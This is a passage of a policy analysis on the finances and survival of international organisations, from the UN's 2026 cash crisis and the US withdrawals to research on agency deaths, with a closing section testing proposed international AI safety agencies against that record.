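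By July the UN's finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, was warning, "We don't have cash beyond August." He planned to stop other payments so that the annual gathering of world leaders could go ahead in September. The Hitavada's *UN risks going broke by Aug end* (2026) reports that 119 of the 193 members had paid by then. China still owed about $430 million of its $635 million for the year, and the United States owed about $2 billion from earlier years.

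In August, a UN treasurer cannot tell whether a missing contribution is late or will never arrive. China usually pays in full by the end of the year, so a bank loan could cover the gap until then if the UN were allowed to borrow. Some of the US delay is also routine, because the US fiscal year begins in October. A loan would not have helped in a year when the largest contributor paid nothing.

One of the UN's own rules made the crisis worse. If the Assembly approved spending of 100 but members paid only 80, the UN spent 80. The rule then counted the missing 20 as savings and required the UN to credit members with it, even though the UN had never received the money. The Assembly changed the rule on 30 June, after officials had called it "Kafkaesque", according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). Correcting this design flaw gave the UN some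 relief, but Ramanathan gave his warning about August the day after the change.

In September the United States paid $725 million towards the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping. At the end of that month it still owed $1.31 billion for the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping. India told the Assembly's budget committee in October that unpaid regular dues had fallen to $1.46 billion from $1.87 billion a year earlier, and that one member owed over 90 percent of them, according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026). Other members owe a larger share of the peacekeeping debt. Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026) reported that members owed more than $6.5 billion in total, so other governments must owe well over $1 billion, nearly all of it for peacekeeping.

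#### Cuts that don't close the gap

The UN's regular budget for 2026 was 7 percent smaller than the year before, and the UN abolished well over 2,000 posts. In October 2025 it also began sending home about a quarter of its peacekeepers. Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a further 1.2 percent cut for 2027 but warned that efficiency would not resolve the crisis.

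He is right because of how the scale of dues works. If the UN cuts its budget by $100 million, it also asks its members for $100 million less. When the United States isn't paying, $78 million of that reduction goes to members who would have paid, so the cut closes the gap by only $22 million.

#### Why the largest contributor did not pay

The United States could afford its dues. Its share of the regular budget was about $767 million, and Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026) puts the State Department's budget for the year at $50.7 billion. The same article traces more than $1 billion of the peacekeeping arrears to a 25 percent cap on the US share of peacekeeping costs, which Congress set in the 1990s and stopped waiving in 2017. The cap reflects a view about fair shares and applies regardless of what the peacekeepers do.

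The money withheld since 2025 is closer to obstruction. The Trump administration has asked Congress to end American funding for most UN bodies and objects to much of what they do. The United States has used arrears to obtain concessions before. Eurasia Review's *United Nations Issues* describes the Helms–Biden agreement of 1999, in which Congress released part of the money the United States owed on conditions that included a lower ceiling on dues. The UN then reduced the ceiling from 25 to 22 percent.

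The UN Charter sets a mild penalty for non-payment. A member can lose its vote in the General Assembly once it owes as much as its dues for the previous two years. For the United States, two years of dues at current rates come to roughly $4.4 billion. Reuters' *Guterres says he expects UN budget contribution from US very soon* (2026) reported that the country owed more than $5 billion in August. After it paid in September, it owed about $4.3 billion, which is close to that threshold, though the administration may have had other reasons to pay. If the threat to its vote did influence the amount, the rule worked as written and still left the UN short of billions of dollars.

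### What earmarking does to the work

The UN crisis concerns money that never arrived. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, studied the effects of funding that comes with conditions. They expected donors' extra reports and procedures to take up time that staff could have spent on projects.

One study compared 7,571 projects approved between 1990 and 2020 by the World Bank, three regional development banks and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD). Each agency's evaluators had rated how well its staff designed and supervised the work, and the study put these ratings on a scale from 1 to 6. A project counted as earmarked if any of its money was earmarked. The study controlled for differences between countries, sectors and years, so that an earmarked school project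 in a war zone would not count against earmarking merely because of the war.

At the World Bank, which supplied 6,246 of the projects, earmarked projects scored about 0.07 points lower on a six-point scale, a small difference. But the Bank spent about 1.5 times as much supervising them as it did comparable projects. Heinzel and colleagues suggest that the Bank partly protects the quality of investment projects by paying for more staff time.

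Donors may also earmark money for politically favoured projects that would have gone badly anyway. To account for this, the study predicted each project's earmarking from its loan type, since some types of World Bank loan attract more earmarked money than others. The estimated loss of quality then rose to more than 0.45 points. But the same method implies that earmarking multiplies supervision costs about twenty times, with a wide margin of error. That is hard to believe, so the simpler estimates are safer.

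The pattern is weaker elsewhere. Earmarked projects did clearly worse at the African Development Bank, by about 0.4 points, but the differences at the Asian and Caribbean banks could be due to chance, and the Caribbean sample had only 14 projects. At IFAD, earmarked projects scored slightly higher, but that difference could also be due to chance. Heinzel and colleagues think IFAD differs because it can raise core money flexibly, so its donors earmark for different reasons. They also found no clear effect of earmarking on whether projects achieved their objectives. There is therefore better evidence that earmarking makes staff less efficient than that it makes agencies fail.

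Donors might reply that they would have given less without earmarking, and a somewhat clumsy project may be better than none. The record gives them some support, because core contributions stayed roughly stable after 1990 while earmarked money grew from almost nothing to about half of these agencies' resources. Earmarking grew partly because parliaments and auditors wanted to see what their country's money had achieved, and partly because donors no longer agreed with each other about priorities. The agencies were competing for funds and were keen to accept earmarked money.

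Dan Honig's *Navigation by Judgment* (2018) suggests that tight control does most harm in unpredictable places and on tasks whose results are hard to count. Honig assembled ratings of more than 14,000 projects by nine aid agencies, some national and some multilateral, and compared British and American projects in Liberia and South Africa in detail. Agencies that let field staff use their own judgement had the greatest advantage under those conditions. Headquarters can manage road building by measuring kilometres, but it has no comparable measure for the reform of a health ministry, and staff who must meet a numerical target may have to ignore what they learn in the field. The pattern fits the complaint of WHO staff that donors' priorities leave them little room to respond to surprises, though with only nine agencies, some other difference between them could explain part of it.

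### Loans and seats on the Security Council

Powerful states can also use an agency's money to reward other governments. This is hard to prove, because a country that matters to Washington may also have a strong economic case for a loan. A good test needs something that makes a country politically valuable for a while without changing its economy.

The General Assembly elects ten temporary members of the Security Council for two-year terms, and a country can't serve two terms in a row. Even when the five permanent members agree, they need votes from some of the ten to pass a resolution. In many regions governments take turns, most regularly in Africa, and only about a fifth of elections are contested. Countries therefore serve largely regardless of whether they need money that year, so researchers can compare the same country before, during and after its term almost as if terms were assigned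 at random.

Three studies by the same economists and political scientist found that members were treated better:

| Study | Data | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2008), in *Global Horse Trading* | 197 countries, 1951–2004 | Members were more likely to have an IMF programme |
| Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009), in *Development aid and international politics* | 157 countries, 1970–2004 | Members received more World Bank projects, but not larger loans |
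| Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2013), in *Politics and IMF Conditionality* | 314 IMF arrangements with 101 countries, 1992–2008 | Members faced about 30 percent fewer conditions |

An IMF condition is a policy change that the borrower must make to keep receiving instalments, such as a smaller budget deficit. The average programme had about eight conditions, and programmes for Council members had about two and a half fewer. The difference was clearest in the steps a government had to take before the first instalment and the targets it had to meet to get the next one. The count doesn't measure how severe each condition was, so a short list may still contain a very painful one.

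Dreher and colleagues call rotation "by no means a random draw", since large countries such as Brazil and Japan win seats unusually often. Comparing each country with itself over time removes most of this problem. A government could still seek a seat just when it is becoming more active abroad, and negotiate more loans for the same reason. But the IMF benefits fall away when the term ends, and the government's greater activity abroad would probably not end on the same date.

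These results show that a seat brings financial benefits, but not who provides them or why. Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, therefore added data on votes on 2,530 resolutions proposed between 1946 and 2015. Temporary members received more American aid and larger IMF and World Bank loans when they voted with the United States, but not when they voted against it.

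The study also found that the United States rewarded its friends with its own aid and less friendly governments through the IMF and World Bank, where American voters were less likely to notice. American aid to Tanzania, which the study classes as relatively friendly, rose from $38 million to $116 million when the country joined the Council in 1975. American aid to Bangladesh, which was moving away from American positions, fell in 1979, while IMF commitments to the country rose from nothing to $85 million, and then to $400 million the next year.

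The voting study is stronger evidence about motive but a weaker experiment, because governments choose how they vote, while their turns on the Council may be close to random. A government already moving towards Washington might have voted with it and borrowed more without one causing the other. The earlier studies are better evidence that political importance brings favours, and the voting study makes American influence the most likely reason.

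The IMF and World Bank charters give the United States no veto over ordinary loans, so these findings fit Stone's theory of informal influence well. They are less useful for explaining failure, because at most ten countries hold these seats at once. The favours therefore affect a small part of lending, and a favoured project may still be a good one. Dreher, Klasen and colleagues (2010), in *The costs of favoritism*, found that World Bank projects for Council members were on average no more likely to get a bad rating than others. The exception was projects for members with heavy short-term debt, perhaps because those countries took money for projects they could not carry out. Malis and colleagues' model implies that politically favoured projects should be worse on average, but these ratings suggest that any such effect is small.

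### Rich agencies that fail and poor ones that succeed

The UN peacekeeping mission in the Congo suggests that lack of money is not the main cause of failure. In November 2012 a rebel group called M23 captured Goma, a city in the east of the country, while UN peacekeepers looked on. The mission had more than 17,000 troops and cost about $1.4 billion a year, making it one of the most expensive in the UN's history. The next spring the Security Council gave it a brigade of about 3,000 soldiers with orders to attack armed groups. By November 2013 the brigade and the Congolese army had defeated M23, although the mission's budget had hardly grown.

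The United States and European governments had also suspended aid to Rwanda, which UN investigators accused of supporting the rebels, and the Congolese army had improved. One of these changes, or the new mandate, mattered more than the extra money. When M23 returned and took Goma again in January 2025, the UN still had thousands of troops nearby.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversaw the destruction of its members' declared chemical weapons on a budget of roughly €70–80 million a year. That was a tiny part of the total cost, as the United States alone spent about $40 billion on destroying its own stockpile. The OPCW's small budget was enough because the governments it inspected were willing to pay for the rest.

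## Exits and closures

A government that stops paying its dues can start again the next year. Leaving an agency is a bigger step, and closing one is usually final. Both have happened often enough over two centuries for researchers to check whether agencies close when powerful members leave, and whether some designs protect them.

### What kills an organisation

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2021), in *What kills international organisations?*, traced 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2006 and found that 216 had ceased to exist by 2016. Deaths clustered around upheavals. The death rate was 35 percent per decade between 1914 and 1923 and 27 percent between 1939 and 1949, but only 8 percent in the calmer years from 1968 to 1978. Security bodies were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones, such as the Universal Postal Union. Young and small organisations were also more likely to end.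 Those that died between 1968 and 1978 had eight members on average, while the survivors had 28.

Strong formal powers protected organisations less than Eilstrup-Sangiovanni had expected. In the 1940s, the organisations that died had slightly more power to settle disputes, monitor members and enforce rules than those that survived. The European Commission for the Danube, founded in 1856, could collect tolls, borrow money and issue binding regulations without its members' approval. Those powers helped it through a near-bankruptcy in 1866 and the Great Depression. But Germany renounced the commission in 1936 and declared it dissolved in 1940, and after the war the Soviet Union refused to revive it on the old terms. The similar Rhine commission survived because the Rhine stayed under Western control.

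The Bank for International Settlements survived an attempt to close it. Seven countries founded it in 1930 to handle German reparations, which ended two years later. In 1944 the Bretton Woods conference, where the United States was the leading power, called for its liquidation. European central bankers lobbied in Washington to keep it, and the bank agreed to return looted gold. It also earned its own income, so no government could cut off its funding.

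Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, tested the role of design more directly. They sampled 150 organisations that existed at some point between 1815 and 2014, balancing the sample by region and subject and deliberately including prominent ones such as the UN and NATO. By 2014, 89 still existed, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by a successor and 9 had merged into another body. Debre and Dijkstra counted only the 36 as deaths, whereas Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also counted successions and mergers.

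They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how a feature changes an organisation's risk of closing in a given year if it has survived until then. They concluded that the size of the secretariat was the only significant predictor of closure. Having more than 50 permanent staff cut the risk by about 77 percent over the whole period, and by about 90 percent in the analyses limited to the years after 1945. Only four organisations of that size closed: the League of Nations, the commission that supervised the occupied Rhineland after the First World War, the Soviet bloc's economic council, and the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, a small computing agency.

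Wars between members, economic decline and the distribution of power among members had no clear effect on whether organizations died. Neither did clauses that let members amend the treaty or withdraw. Majority voting is a partial exception to the main result. The coefficients imply that it raised an organization's risk of death for roughly the first 13 years and lowered it after that.

The finding about staff is weaker than it appears. Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff figures for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps were among those that had failed. They classed an organisation as small if they found no sign that it had a sizeable staff, which could exaggerate how often organisations with small secretariats failed. States also hire more people for agencies they value, so a large staff may reflect that support rather than protect an agency independently. Debre and Dijkstra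 deliberately leave that question open. With only 36 deaths, the analysis could also easily miss a moderate effect of war or power.

Political upheaval does seem to explain the closures of large organisations. Debre and Dijkstra link three of the four closures to German rearmament, the Second World War and the end of the Cold War. A large secretariat may help an agency survive ordinary disputes, but it can't keep the agency going after the political order behind it collapses.

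### When a powerful member leaves

*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) tracks 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. It compares the risk of death in the year after a member announced its withdrawal with the risk at other times.

After a member left, an organization's estimated risk of death was about 1.6 times the usual level, with a margin of error from about 0.4 to 6 times. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that the average exit does not make death more likely. The difference could easily be due to chance, but their data don't rule out a substantial effect. After a founding member left, the risk was clearly higher, at about five times the usual level.

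Exits by economically powerful members were instead associated with a lower risk of death. The estimated reduction is so extreme that almost certainly no organisation in the analysis died in the year after such an exit, so the size of the estimate is not informative. In the raw counts, powerful members left 51 organisations, of which 44 survived and five died. This death rate of about 10 percent compares with 25 percent for the whole dataset. However, the study did not control for the size of the secretariat, so some of these organisations may have survived because they were large.

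"Powerful" here means powerful relative to the other members, so it can describe a fairly poor country in a small regional body. The American record is more relevant to great powers. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that the United States withdrew from 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011, that none of them closed, and that it later rejoined six. This count evidently omits the International Tin Council, which they discuss elsewhere. The United States and Brazil left the council in 1982 by not signing a new treaty. It failed to hold up the price of tin in 1985 and closed in 1990. New technology and production by non-members had already undermined it, so the American exit was probably not the main cause.

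The United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) shows how an agency can survive a great power's exit. The United States announced in 1995 that it would leave, calling UNIDO ineffective, and its exit removed a quarter of the budget. UNIDO cut staff and reorganised. Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money, but the United States did not return.

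The International Bauxite Association collapsed within a few years of Australia announcing its exit in 1991. Australia mined 30 percent of the world's bauxite, and the association, which existed to coordinate producers, could do little without the largest one. UNIDO could run fewer projects with less money, but an organisation that depends on a particular member's market, territory or information cannot scale down its work in the same way when that member leaves.

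Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found that organisations were more likely to survive when the departing member later returned. This is partly true by definition, since no state can rejoin an organisation that has died. The result for founders is also hard to read as cause and effect. Several founders left OCAM, an organisation of former French colonies in Africa, in the 1960s and 1970s, and it died in 1985. Quarrels among its members about its purpose and about relations with France probably caused both the exits and the death.

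### Alive but not working

An agency can also survive without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 organisations that promoted free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. For each year, Gray used a standard economic formula, the gravity model, to predict how much the members would trade given their wealth, distance from each other and ties such as a common language. An organisation counted as alive if it met at least once that year and its members traded at least as much as predicted. If it met but its members traded less than predicted, Gray called it a zombie.

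About 52 percent of the organizations were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead. A study that recorded only deaths would have counted the zombies, which were most of the failures, as survivors.

Gray found that organisations were more likely to be alive if their staff had more independence in practice, which fits Lall's results, and if their headquarters were in an attractive city. Gray measured attractiveness by the hardship pay that the US State Department gives its employees in each place. For example, two African trade organisations share many members, but one has its secretariat in Gaborone, where American diplomats got no hardship pay, and the other in Lusaka, where by 2007 they got an extra 20 percent. Gray argues that good staff prefer Gaborone.

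Trade is a harsh test, because bad roads or a civil war can hold it down whatever the secretariat does. Those conditions also raise hardship pay, so the link between an organisation's location and its success may have little to do with recruitment. The zombie category is still useful because it separates organisations that function from those that only survive, which the survival studies group together. The FAO, for example, has poor performance ratings but is large enough to fall in the group that Debre and Dijkstra find most likely to survive. They say that survival is weak evidence of effectiveness. The WTO has also survived, but without a working Appellate Body.

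Closure can even be a good sign if an organisation has finished its job. The survival studies are therefore good evidence of how easily states can destroy an agency, but not of whether they can stop it from working.

### Trading vetoes for exits

A state that expects to lose votes can protect itself with a right to block decisions or a right to leave. In *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue that founders treat these rights as substitutes. Strong states want weak states to join, and weak states want protection against being outvoted later. If the treaty gives them a veto, they have less need for an exit clause.

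| How the organisation decides | Share of founding treaties with an exit clause |
|---|---|
| Unanimity | 41 percent |
| Majority, with equal votes | 57 percent |
| Weighted votes | 77 percent |

The negotiations over the IMF in 1944 fit this explanation. Small countries worried that rich countries would have most of the votes in the fund, and they got a right to withdraw. An adviser to the US State Department wrote that this right "acts as a brake" on the large voters, who would not want to drive the others out.

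The percentages alone don't prove that states traded one right for the other. Many organisations with weighted votes are banks or funds, which need exit rules anyway to settle what a departing member owes or is owed. But *Insuring the weak*, an earlier paper by the same researchers on organisations created between 1945 and 2014, also reports a regression analysis that supports the insurance explanation.

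A designer who removes vetoes should therefore expect members to ask for an easy way out. Founders may intend the exit clause for weak states, but strong states can use it too, and their departure does more damage. Suppose membership is worth 10 a year to a great power and each vote it loses reduces that value by 3. It will accept three defeats a year but leave over a fourth. If the other members want to keep it, they will hold back the fourth proposal, so the threat of exit works as a limited veto. They still get three decisions that a real veto would have blocked. But a single defeat that reduces the value by 12 will make the great power leave at once. Removing the veto therefore helps more with frequent decisions of moderate importance than with the rare ones that matter most to a great power.

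Leaving out the exit clause would not solve this problem. The WHO's constitution has no such clause, but the United States reserved a right to leave on a year's notice when it joined in 1948, and it has now used that right. Including a clause may do little harm, since Daßler and colleagues report that exit clauses do not make withdrawal more likely.

Daßler and colleagues suggest giving declining and rising powers special privileges, such as vetoes or senior posts, and penalizing powerful members that leave. The privileges would bring back some of the obstruction the designer was trying to remove. The penalties would help only if the great power accepted them at the founding and paid them when it left. The agency could more easily keep a deposit it already held than collect a payment promised for later.

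### The American withdrawals

The United States is now testing the agencies' resilience on a much larger scale. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered his government to withdraw from 66 bodies, 31 of them in the UN system. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), followed a review he had requested eleven months earlier. It does not include the WHO, which the United States was already leaving, or UNESCO, where the US exit takes effect at the end of December 2026.

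Fewer than 66 agencies are losing a member, because some of the UN entries, such as the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, are parts of the UN secretariat and have no separate membership. For UN bodies, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law". The UN's regular budget pays for the department, so the United States would have to withhold part of its UN dues to stop funding it.

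The bodies on the list also differ in how exposed they are to an American exit. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has nearly every country as a member and should survive easily, though it may lose American money and the help of American government scientists. The Commission for Environmental Cooperation has only Canada, Mexico and the United States as members. If the United States leaves, the commission will no longer meet the usual definition of an international organisation, which requires at least three member states, even if the other two carry on. For this reason, Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas excluded cases in which an exit automatically counted as an organisation's death.

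The list also includes small bodies for cotton, tropical timber, and lead and zinc. Several commodity organisations have closed after members left, but those organisations mostly tried to manage supply or prices. A body that mainly publishes statistics can continue with fewer members, although its figures will be worse if a large producer stops reporting.

#### The World Health Organization

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The United States had provided roughly a sixth of the WHO's money, and it left without paying about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025. It had joined on the condition that it pay its dues for the current year before leaving, but the WHO could not force it to do so.

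The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. It also halved its senior management team. In November 2025 it told members that it expected to lose about 2,400 of its 9,400 posts by June 2026. The American exit was the largest cause of these losses, but foreign aid cuts by other governments also contributed.

Some programmes were more exposed than the total suggests. The United States had been the only funder of a network of more than 700 laboratories that test for measles and rubella. The network cost around $8 million a year, which another donor could replace fairly easily if it chose to.

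The remaining members responded partly as UNIDO's members had. In May 2025 they approved the second increase in dues and adopted the Pandemic Agreement, although the United States had withdrawn from the negotiations. China promised $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year, compared with more than $600 million a year from the United States in 2022–23. Some of China's money may overlap with the higher dues it has to pay anyway. Argentina announced it would follow the United States out.

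By late 2026 the WHO was smaller but still working, and it had declared the new Ebola emergency quickly. Talks on the annex to the Pandemic Agreement continued but were still deadlocked after the American exit, so a great power's departure can end its own obstruction without resolving disagreements among the remaining members.

The exit may already have damaged the WHO's work in ways that are hard to see. With more staff, for example, the WHO might have helped to find the 2026 Ebola outbreak sooner, but local problems also delayed its detection. Only a detailed inquiry could show how much the lost staff and money mattered.

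The survival studies offer limited guidance on the US withdrawal from the WHO. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that exits by founders raise an organization's risk of death while exits by powerful members lower it, and the United States was both a founder of the WHO and its richest member. The WHO's large staff and nearly universal membership make closure very unlikely. It is more likely to become a zombie, and Gray's evidence suggests that its ability to recruit and keep good people is a useful indicator of that risk.

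It is also too early to count deaths among the 66 bodies, because researchers usually class an inactive organisation as dead only after ten years without a meeting. It is unclear, too, whether the United States will return. Powerful states later rejoined in about half of the cases that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied, but the United States, which announced its exit from UNESCO in 1983, did not rejoin until 2003. Their data also contain no example of the largest economy leaving dozens of bodies at once. Denmark and Switzerland could give extra money to UNIDO in the 1990s, but a few donors can't rescue every agency at the same time.

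### What experts expect

Because the past may be a poor guide to this situation, Verhaegen, Dijkstra and Sommerer asked 763 experts in August and September 2025 which features would help an organisation cope (*The Effect of Institutional Design on IOs' Ability to Deal with Challenges*, 2026). Each expert compared pairs of fictional organisations that differed in several features at once, and judged how likely each organisation was to survive and carry out its mandate if it faced deadlock, the withdrawal of a state or a shortage of money. This method, called a conjoint experiment, varies the features systematically so that researchers can estimate how much each one affects the experts' judgements.

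States' compliance with the organisation's rules stood out among the features. Most other features helped against some problems but not others. The ability to react quickly mattered particularly when money was short, and policy initiatives by the organisation's own leaders did most to break a deadlock. In the same survey, experts rated 110 real organisations. *Robust effective and democratic global governance* (2025), the first report on the results, says that only a few scored high on effectiveness, robustness and democracy together.

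The experiment measures what experts believe, and many of them presumably know the studies described above. It can't show that a fast-moving secretariat would survive a budget crisis. Still, the results give designers some reason to write charters that let an agency's head propose policies and move money quickly. A charter can also make violations easier to detect or more expensive, as the tanker rules did, but whether a great power complies remains largely its own decision.

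## Proposed AI agencies tested against this record

Most designs for an international AI agency start from the IAEA. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and found that nuclear models dominate proposals about catastrophic risks from AI. These proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Training such models takes huge numbers of calculations on specialised chips in large data centres. In principle, inspectors could monitor the chips and data centres much as they now monitor uranium and enrichment plants.

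### Three designs

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would write safety standards, check whether states and companies meet them, and promote research and wider access to the technology. It would grow out of the AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test new models. At first it would only compare what companies publish with what they promised. Later it would monitor data centres remotely, for example by sending a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't return the solution in time may be in use for an undeclared training run, but the test doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. On-site inspections would come last, and only at the largest data centres.

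A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would bar its members from selling large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that had failed to meet the agency's standards. Belfield sees advantages in including China but thinks an agency of American allies is more likely, because of hostility between the United States and China, Chinese anger at American export controls and Western fears of espionage. The plan does not specify the agency's voting rule or budget.

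Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who headed the OPCW until 2018, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Robinson also supports an older, more specific plan from The Elders, a group of former leaders to which she belongs. One or more countries would ask the UN General Assembly to have the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, draft a treaty. The treaty would create an AI safety agency modelled on the IAEA, and poorer countries would share in AI's benefits. Any state could presumably join, and the drafters would have to settle the voting rule, the inspections and the funding. Robinson repeated the proposal in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*, after an AI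 summit in Seoul that had produced only voluntary commitments.

The IAEA and the WHO are mixed precedents for an AI agency. The IAEA cannot make states accept its stronger inspections, and the WHO still cannot enter a country uninvited. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which Üzümcü used to lead, did better, but the two countries with the most chemical weapons had already partly decided to give them up.

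In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would need less access. Belfield explains that it would certify countries rather than inspect companies or data centres, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national aviation authorities. Members could refuse imports that relied on AI from countries without a certificate. This would protect secrets better, but it would depend on governments policing their own companies honestly. The countries that registered tankers seldom prosecuted the ships' captains, and a government whose companies lead the world in AI has stronger reasons to be lenient.

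### Voting and money

Drafters of an AI agency would have to borrow its voting rule and source of funds from existing agencies. One government's objection was enough to end the WTO's Appellate Body, and majority voting deals with that kind of failure. Sommerer and colleagues also found that output grew faster where states had given up their vetoes. An AI agency would need majority voting most for updating its technical rules.

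Belfield proposes extra scrutiny for training runs above a threshold, which several governments had set at around 10²⁶ calculations when the plan was written. The threshold would rise over time so that it covered only a few of the largest models. But better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If they cut it to a third each year, a dangerous ability that takes 3 × 10²⁶ calculations today would take 10²⁶ in a year and about 0.3 × 10²⁶ in two years, well below the threshold. Members would then have to lower the threshold or replace it, and under consensus any government with a company just below the threshold could block the change.

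The tanker treaty has a better procedure. Changes to its technical annexes take effect on a set date unless objections come from a third of the members or from members with half of the world's merchant tonnage. A similar rule could keep an AI agency's standards current. It would not stop a great power from ignoring a standard or leaving, so it suits frequent technical updates much better than an order to halt a training run.

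Independent income helps protect an agency from both money shortages and pressure from donors. The Bank for International Settlements earned its own income and survived an attempt to close it, while the UN nearly ran out of cash because one government didn't pay. An AI agency could charge a fee on advanced chips. If buyers spent $200 billion a year on them, a 0.1 percent fee would raise $200 million, more than the IAEA's regular budget for safeguards.

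The fee would depend on governments making companies collect it. Belfield lists six companies whose reports would be enough for a basic registry of advanced chips: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. All but TSMC are American, so the US government could stop much of the money about as easily as it stops paying dues. Money would not secure access for inspectors either. The OPCW managed on a small budget because the governments it inspected were willing to cooperate.

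### Expert staff

Skilled staff help an agency resist bad advice and political interference. Lall traced much of the World Food Programme's independence to logistical expertise that government delegates lacked, and in Malis and colleagues' model, greater expertise makes staff less biased towards the dominant state. An AI agency would struggle to hire skilled staff, because most AI experts work for the companies it would inspect and earn far more there than international civil servants do. It could borrow staff from the national safety institutes, but other members might suspect them of serving their home governments.

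Inspectors' expertise can also make access harder to get. Hatz describes Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing more complex technology requires more trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information. An inspector who knows enough to judge whether a model is safe may also know enough to explain to a rival how it works. States can already refuse individual IAEA inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced ones.

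Before 1991, the IAEA's inspectors were good scientists, but the agency allotted their inspections according to how much nuclear material each country declared. An AI agency that allotted its visits by the number of declared chips would make the same mistake and spend most of its time on the companies that reported most fully.

### Automatic penalties

A violator's friends cannot block a penalty that takes effect without a vote. The Secure Chips Agreement could work this way, much like the WTO's negative consensus and the port checks on tankers. Advanced chips go out of date within years or even months, as Belfield points out, so a country could not protect itself for long by stockpiling them. The supply chain runs through a handful of companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so few governments would have to act.

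The penalty would hurt countries that import chips most, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. China has less to lose because it has faced American chip controls since October 2022, although the agreement would offer it a way to regain access. The United States would be the hardest to punish. American AI companies can't do without Dutch and Taiwanese products, but neither government seems likely to cut off the country it relies on for defence.

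An automatic rule would also take a bargaining tool away from Washington. The United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Under the proposed agreement, the agency's findings would decide who could buy chips. China could buy them if it complied, even if Washington objected, while a friendly government that broke the rules could not. The rule would therefore work best against smaller states and private companies, as the tanker rules did, and only while the United States was willing to follow it.

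### A small founding group

Starting with a few willing states avoids the kind of deadlock that has held up the annex to the Pandemic Agreement. The European Union, China and others did this when they set up the appeal arrangement without the United States. Belfield's version, a group of American allies, would include the main chip suppliers but leave out China, the state those allies most want to check.

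As Koremenos and colleagues noted, excluding the likely offender can defeat an agreement's purpose. The likely offender may also refuse to join. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials for bombs and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz summarises, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. China could reasonably object on the same grounds if American allies founded an AI agency and then invited China to join on their terms.

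If the United States and China founded the agency by themselves, it would have the right members but no others to keep it running, so it would end as soon as either one left. The best founding group probably includes both powers and enough other states to keep the staff and laboratories going while either is absent. No drafting rule can produce that group if either power doesn't want to join.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

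Critics of an IAEA for AI say that states disagree about the risks, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield replies to the first objection that governments already agree on a good deal and that tests of new models will supply better evidence. Belfield's reply to the second is that training needs very visible equipment. If past growth continued, a frontier training run in 2030 would use tens of millions of chips and about 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. Many steps in making AI chips also have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods that exporters control has between 6 and 59.

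Defenders of the IAEA reply that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for violations. Belfield adds that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it. This is a fair answer to the claim that the agency has simply failed. The agency missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991, but stronger inspections later revealed South Korea's experiments.

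The IAEA has succeeded mostly with states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises accept voluntary inspections at civilian sites, and the agency has no authority over their arsenals. An AI agency would have to inspect the leading powers, so even a perfect IAEA record would be weak evidence that it could succeed.

A closer precedent is arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union, which involved no agency. Belfield writes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up agreements for years, and that the treaties of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. The two powers first agreed to regular inspections of each other's missile sites in 1987.

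#### Checking chips without seeing secrets

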